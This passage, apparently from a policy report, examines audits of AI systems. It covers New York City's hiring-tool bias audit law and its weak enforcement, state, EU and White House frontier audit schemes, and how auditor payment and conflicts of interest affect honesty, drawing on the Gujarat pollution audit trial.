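The trial was small and tested only half of the method. The researchers did not collect the data, performance records or documents that they tell assessors to examine. On their own scale, neither system could have earned a better grade than "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". They also did not interview anyone seeking housing. Two experts from large financial companies thought the framework would work, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation and an interview. The researchers acknowledge that only a study over several years could establish whether organisations improve after such a review.

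Both tools also appear to have been built in-house, since their developers were among the people interviewed. A buyer would have to persuade the supplier to make its developers available, and the contract would need another term to cover this.

### Who is responsible for what?

When a bought system fails, the supplier and the buyer may each have lacked information the other had. Epic knew that its second sepsis model was unreliable in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, and it recommended disregarding those scores. But each hospital has to find out how often its own patients develop sepsis before a blood count comes back. This happened in 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory. The model could not have given a reliable warning for any of these patients, and no one could have learned this from Epic's accuracy figures or the hospitals' laboratory records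 alone.

The supplier and the hospital should each be responsible for what they can see and change. The supplier is responsible for how it trained and tested the model, the limits it knows about, and every update. The hospital is responsible for choosing the patients, setting the alert threshold, and having enough nurses to respond. Both are responsible for the connection between the model and the hospital's records, so each should name someone to investigate when that connection fails.

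The hospital can't delegate the decision to use the system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that an accredited firm's test does not cover later changes, differences in deployment or problems connecting to other systems, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk. A hospital with no analysts and a supplier that discloses little will struggle to judge that risk. If the hospital cannot get the evidence from the supplier, a neighbouring hospital or an outside tester, it has good reason not to turn the system on.

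Responsibility can also be unclear inside the hospital. In the 2024 survey, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four such people or groups. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but the hospital also has to record which of them can turn the alerts off.

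## What happens when governments require audits or ask for them?

METR's reviews and Singapore's testing scheme covered only organisations that volunteered. A law can cover the rest if it is clear who must comply and somebody checks that they do. New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, and its law is the best-studied mandate of this kind.

### New York's bias audit

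Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent audit less than a year old, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

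The audit is mostly arithmetic. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

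Suppose 4,000 men and 4,000 women apply for the warehouse jobs in the earlier hiring example, and 400 of each are qualified. The biased software interviews qualified men and qualified women at their earlier rates, along with a fifth of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants interviewed | 392 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 720 of 3,600 | 720 of 3,600 |
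| All applicants interviewed | 1,112 of 4,000 | 1,060 of 4,000 |
| Selection rate | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 26.5 / 27.8 = 0.95 |

US regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The software's ratio of 0.95 is well above that threshold, although it rejects 15 percent of qualified women and only 2 percent of qualified men. The audit misses this difference because the auditor does not have to find out who was qualified. The ratio can also wrongly suggest discrimination, since a perfectly accurate tool would produce a low ratio if a much smaller share of one group were qualified.

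A low impact ratio has no direct consequence under the city's law. The city's rule gives an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75 percent of Hispanic men and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

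Missing data can also change the result. Another example in *The Rules of the City of New York* gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, based on 170 selected out of 390. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, their selection rate would fall to 170 out of 412 and the ratio to just under 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that such missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in the audits employers had published.

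### The search for audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

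The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent by email. But a longer search had similar results. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours looking and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

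The city has no public register of audits, so each employer decides where on its website to post its audit. Students found some in page footers and others among privacy notices and diversity statements. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results and made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

Nearly all the audits that employers published were favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. Auditors said in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the researchers could not establish why.

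The law gives employers with the most biased tools the strongest reason to break it and withhold their audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Losing a discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit would be evidence for the other side.

### How employers could exempt themselves

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's definition, a tool does this only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. All three tests depend on what recruiters do with the output, which outsiders cannot see.

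Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different duties. The first gives the software's score more weight than anything else, so it needs an audit. The second says it gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight, so it needs none. If busy recruiters at the second company nearly always follow the score, the software has just as much influence there, but an applicant has no formal way to challenge the company's description.

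This narrow definition was partly a result of lobbying. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) examined 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, and warned that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Ben Fichter, whose company ConductorAI had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, later said that many employers were claiming exemption on this basis, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

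When Wright and colleagues wrote to employers about their findings, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such tools, may use an exempt one, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that should, so they can't calculate a rate of violation or tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

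The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly.

### What the auditors experienced

*Auditing Work* is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. One compared it to "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

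Auditors had serious trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on employers because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere, but those companies often hold the data that auditors need. Some refused to release it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

Some of the data that auditors received was poor. City rules do not allow employers to guess an applicant's race or sex, yet auditors reported that people still inferred both from names. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male and half female. If the client had also applied that split to the people the tool selected, the impact ratio would have been 1 regardless of whom the tool selected. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows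 from a client's data "that would give stellar results", since the city gave almost no guidance on sampling.

Interviewees also disagreed about who could call themselves an auditor. The rule excludes anyone who helped build or use the tool, and anyone with a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor. But some employers had their own staff do early audits because they considered another department independent enough. Some interviewees thought an auditor could also advise a client on fixing problems, while others rejected the title of auditor because they wanted to give advice.

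### How the city enforced the law

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, said in testimony on another bill that it had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach". Few complaints are weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants who never learn that software scored them would not know to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises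 Improvements*. (Their firm sells AI audits, and so gains from stricter enforcement.)

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies published the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had reviewed only companies whose audits researchers had already found online, so it did not check any that had published nothing.

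Wright and colleagues understood that the city could act only on complaints, but the Comptroller concluded that it is allowed to look for violations on its own initiative and rarely does. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to start searching for violations proactively. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a department that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would be unlikely to have such evidence.

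Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has since given the department more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The department has agreed to interview recruiters and watch tools in use where appropriate, which could help investigators test an employer's claim to be exempt. But they would have to do this one employer at a time, because the definition has not changed.

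### Illinois requires audits of frontier developers

Illinois has passed a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on the companies that build the most capable models. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to five, the House then approved it by 110 to none, and the governor has signed it. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits under it start in January 2028.

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 advanced chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Probably only a handful of companies meet both conditions.

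These thresholds make it much harder for companies to exempt themselves than New York's definition does. A company cannot get below $500 million in revenue by changing how it describes its decisions. The number of operations is harder to check, because the developer holds the training records, but outsiders can estimate it from a model's size and the hardware the company owns. A developer just above the threshold could still dispute which computing counts.

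The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what it must cover:

- how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- cybersecurity and internal governance
- evaluations by third parties
- risks from the company's own use of its models

A developer also has to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents.

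An independent auditor must examine the developer once a year. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation and advised on the bill's wording, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that such auditors need access to a company's internal systems to verify that it follows its safety protocols and the law. The Act has rules on the auditor's access and on how the parties report, keep and publish the results. It also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so the public will not see everything that officials receive.

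Since the Act requires each company to write and follow its own framework, the auditor will take many of the criteria from the company, as METR did in its reviews. Stelling and colleagues found that no company's framework stated an acceptable probability of severe harm. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without learning whether its models are safe enough. The legal duty still makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, because an outsider will check every year.

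The state can seek civil penalties for violations of the Act. Private individuals cannot sue under it, so people harmed by a model would need another legal basis for a claim. The Act also protects employees who report violations, which may help an auditor learn of records that a company left out.

### California and New York State

Two larger states regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that none were.

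New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and also does not require audits. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Both laws allow fines, and California's forbids companies to make materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. Without an audit, a state would mostly depend on whistleblowers, incidents or its own investigations to discover that a statement was false.

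California has since passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

These laws deal with the confusion over who counts as an auditor in New York City. A register gives clients and officials a list of names, and the state could remove an auditor who does bad work. How much a listing shows about an auditor's competence depends on the conditions for joining. If the conditions are strict, California may not have enough auditors, and if they are loose, registration will be little evidence of competence.

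Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. For now, Illinois is creating demand for frontier audits while California is regulating potential auditors, though a state could do both.

### The European Union

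The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit decisions. A provider may not sell such a system until it has completed the assessment and shown that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Harmonised standards, most of which are late, will make many of these requirements more precise.

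For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration of conformity. In the terms of this field, that is first-party review. An outside body, called a notified body, takes part in two main cases:

- Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need one if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. A provider that has applied them can choose to do the assessment itself.
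- Products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, have their AI components assessed as part of that process.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. National authorities can demand documents, test a system and order a company to withdraw it from the market.

Hiring software would be harder to exempt from the EU AI Act than from New York's law. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, as software that ranks applicants by predicted performance does. An employer cannot avoid the law by having a recruiter make the final decision. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and authorities can ask to see them.

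The duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The July amendment to the Act moved that date to 2 December 2027, and moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A company that sells hiring software in Europe therefore gets about 16 more months before it must complete even its own assessment.

The most capable general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which developers can follow by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty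 when judging the risk.

That second exception may matter a lot, because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer with demanding security conditions or a tight schedule might easily find no one suitable. The code asks for an outside evaluation of the model, which is narrower than the company-wide audit that Illinois requires. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them.

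### The White House accord

The US government has asked for audits without legislating. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. SpaceX had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, earlier that year, and some reports list xAI as the signatory instead. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord had four commitments but no dates. The companies later agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House published them on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

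| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |

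A company could meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, which models and records the auditor may see, whether the results will be public, or what happens if the results are bad. It is unclear, for example, whether Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR would count.

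The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its safety controls. An auditor who starts in January may have no standards to audit against, or may help write them and then judge whether the company meets them.

The accord's advantage over a new law is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have an auditor a year before the first Illinois audits begin. The auditors could use 2027 to find out which records they need and which requests companies resist. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can end the arrangement without breaking any law.

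### Would these schemes avoid New York's failures?

The city's law failed at several separate points, and a new scheme could fix some of them and still fail at another.

| Scheme | Who decides whether it applies | Outside examiner's access | Consequence of a bad result | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employer, in practice | Depends on the vendor | None under this law | City, mostly after complaints |
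| Illinois | Fixed size thresholds | Legal right | Publication, and penalties if the company broke the Act | State |
| EU, high-risk systems | A list of uses, with exemptions | Usually no outside examiner | Provider may not sell the system | National authorities |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developers choose to sign | Promised by signatories | Developer reconsiders the risk | European Commission |
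| White House accord | Companies choose to sign | Undefined | Undefined | Each company's board |

Illinois avoids New York's worst problems. The state can work out roughly which companies must have an audit, so a missing report will be easy to notice. Illinois also puts the duty on the developer, which holds the evidence, whereas employers in New York had to ask a software company for it. Enforcement should be easier too, because officials who receive perhaps ten reports a year can read them all closely. They will need technical staff to do so, since New York's officials had the audits of 32 companies and still missed most of the problems.

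The Illinois Act also sets no standard that a developer's safeguards must meet. An auditor might report that the safeguards are weak, but if the developer has followed its own framework, the Act gives no obvious ground for stopping a release. The EU bars the sale of hiring software that fails its requirements, but the company itself assesses whether the software meets them. Only a few EU rules, such as those for medical devices, both require an outside examiner and allow a product to be kept off the market.

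Legislators could add a pass mark to a law like Illinois's, but they would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which neither the companies nor the standards bodies have done. A more modest law would require each developer to state its own risk limit before the audit, publish the auditor's finding against that limit, and explain in writing any decision to deploy a model that exceeds it. New York's experience suggests that such a law would also need a central register and a fine large enough to make hiding a bad result more expensive than publishing it.

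## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This makes each developer its auditor's customer. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor, so even an honest one has a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt. Brundage and colleagues warn that such bias can be unconscious, and say it turned some financial auditing into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor may still expect future work to depend on it.

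An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence can discourage evaluators from publishing findings that might end the relationship. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but an evaluator that loses access to one leading developer may be unable to study a large part of its field.

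### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Under the scheme's rules, the regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

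A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800, but auditors sold reports for as little as $200 to $300. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

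- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover honest work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from $700 to $1,050 depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at some of those plants too, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

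| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | About $480, from the plant | About $900, from the pool |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of particle readings as legal, but the colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

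Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations when the pool paid them. These firms already had the skill and the certificate to do honest work, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 percent reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

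The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mostly where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences.

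Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

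Leaders of the state pollution board approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors at random.

### What carries over to AI?

AI auditors have the same incentives as Gujarat's, but their work is harder to check. Two chemists who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two AI evaluators can honestly get very different results, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half after people read the transcripts. If a repeat test finds a danger that the first auditor missed, the first auditor may have been dishonest, less skilled or short of computing power. An accuracy bonus could reward auditors for copying the checker's methods, even if both had missed the same danger.

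Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions. A second auditor with a New York employer's raw data could recalculate the impact ratios and would quickly find any invented figures for applicants' sex. At a frontier developer, a second team could check whether the final model matches the tested version, or whether the right people signed the release decision.

The small number of frontier developers makes random checks a weaker deterrent. Suppose each audit has a one-in-five chance of a repeat check. An auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked, but an auditor who falsifies two has only a 36 percent chance. A frontier auditor might have just two or three clients, so an oversight body would have to repeat a much larger share of the work.

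Random assignment also costs more when auditors need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an auditor might stay with a client for more than a year. For example, a regulator could assign an auditor to a developer for three years without letting the developer end the arrangement early.

### How AI evaluators are funded

AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropists and AI developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some avoid developers' money, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic's research speed. According to a staff comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood Research, another safety organisation, depends little on official relationships with developers and so could survive losing them.

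Philanthropic money can have ties to AI companies too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1. Many get money from charities whose wealthy donors have also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if an oil company's investors funded the groups that check its pollution.

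A second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), looks for gaps in AEF-1. The standard includes a question about whether an evaluator's staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but none specifically about recent jobs or pending offers. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

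AEF-1 also bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the work.

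These ties are evidence of a conflict of interest, but not of biased results. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, and it told readers about the job discussions. But nobody has independently repeated its work, the way the colleges did in Gujarat, so outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without the ties. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and some readers will conclude that one would.

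A more conventional commercial market is growing alongside the non-profits. In 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, announced a joint service. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over security and data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular testing suits products that change often, but a supplier that pays for a certificate to attract customers has the same power over its assessor as the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

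### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and embedded evaluators

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An evaluator could publish its funding, its staff's shareholdings, and any recent or prospective jobs with developers. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period at almost no expense, though staff would lose some privacy. Readers would then know about a conflict but would still have to guess how much it affected the findings.

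A cooling-off period keeps people from auditing a company soon after working there, or from joining it soon after auditing it. This reduces the number of auditors in a field where perhaps a few hundred people specialise in frontier safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work for an audit without leading it. They also suggest barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies may not be able to sell their shares quickly, so the ban would exclude some of the people who know the systems best from leading audits.

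Auditors in other fields often limit the share of their annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. A firm whose clients each paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent. Because there are so few frontier developers, an audit firm would have to serve nearly all of them, find other business, or accept a higher limit.

Embedding evaluators inside a company gives them better access but can weaken their independence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for the industry on 12 September, and Anthropic later gave a METR team employee-like access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The legal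 scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. If Chiodo is right on both points, keeping auditors away from staff would protect their independence but make their audits worse. Rotating auditors between companies might be a better compromise, though each move would take time and expose another developer's secrets to them.

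### Who else could pay?

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into, because many assessors are too small to risk losing a client. A compulsory levy need not be large. Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million audit at the second AI Assurance Level, and a second team repeats two of the audits in full, for a total of $12 million. If each developer has annual revenue of only $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, a levy of 0.24 percent of revenue would cover the total.

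The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the scheme closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. A developer could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. But the fee scheme would be optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. The paper also warns of growing partisan influence on US agencies, and a federal clearinghouse might be exposed to that influence too.

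Government funding would avoid collecting money from developers, but it would make evaluators depend on political support. Insurers could also fund audits, and they have good reason to want accurate ones because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers are starting to exclude AI harms from their policies, and that insurance suits ordinary operational risks better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might sensibly pay to audit a bank's chatbot, but it would have little basis for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

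Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial. In January 2026 they asked for progress on alternatives by the end of the year, before the industry's existing habits become entrenched. Under the Illinois law, signed in July, developers still commission their own audits.

### Accreditation and liability

Certification firms argue that the industry should use the professional rules that already exist. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the White House accord leaves auditors' independence and qualifications undefined. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules.)

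Accreditation can help buyers find competent firms, but it does less to address the conflict of interest. In Gujarat, certified auditors falsified nearly a third of their readings while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Audit firms will also pass on some of the cost of accreditation to their clients, and Desai acknowledges that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers.

Brundage and colleagues want a new accreditation scheme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The scheme could also train university researchers as part-time auditors, which would bring in people who don't depend on the industry for their income. The accrediting body would have to be willing to withdraw accreditation, since auditors in Gujarat were evidently not worried by the threat of losing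 their certificates.

Making auditors legally liable for careless work would give them a reason to be strict regardless of who pays them. But a small evaluator could not pay for the damage from a major AI failure, so liability would also give it another reason to avoid auditing the most dangerous systems. Making the lead auditor personally accountable by requiring them to sign the findings would cost less, and evidence from financial auditing suggests that this improves audits.

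### An auditor of auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work, and investigates and fines firms that break its rules. Miles Brundage and colleagues, including researchers at AVERI, the institute he leads, propose a similar non-profit body for AI.

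The new body would set standards for private auditors and check their work. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries and change its methods faster than a ministry. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board, and several governments could appoint members. The proposal's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work from it.

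The PCAOB has a mixed record. When Congress created the board, it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The PCAOB was already in place during the rubber-stamping that preceded the 2008 crisis.

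The board has also failed to keep its inspection plans secret. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because former PCAOB staff had brought it confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff used the lists to revise their work before the inspectors arrived. An AI oversight body would need to set cooling-off periods for its staff and, like the Gujarat colleges, keep its checks secret.

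It would also need legislation and experts. Hiring 50 experienced evaluators from a field of a few hundred would leave fewer to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to fill the gap at first. That pressure will be weakest on a developer that uses its most capable models only internally and has little to sell.

### The industry's standards body

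In September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government supervision.

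A self-regulatory body for AI could start work sooner than a new government agency and would find it easier to hire experts. If every developer had to use it, none could shop for a lenient auditor. But the developers might jointly fund and govern it, and they would all benefit from standards they could easily meet. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because US law gives it that power. A voluntary AI body could expel a developer, but the developer could keep releasing models.

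Elon Musk suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models. A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, which a paid auditor may lack. But it also has reasons to exaggerate those faults, to learn the other company's secrets, or to go easy on a company that will soon test the competitor's models in return.

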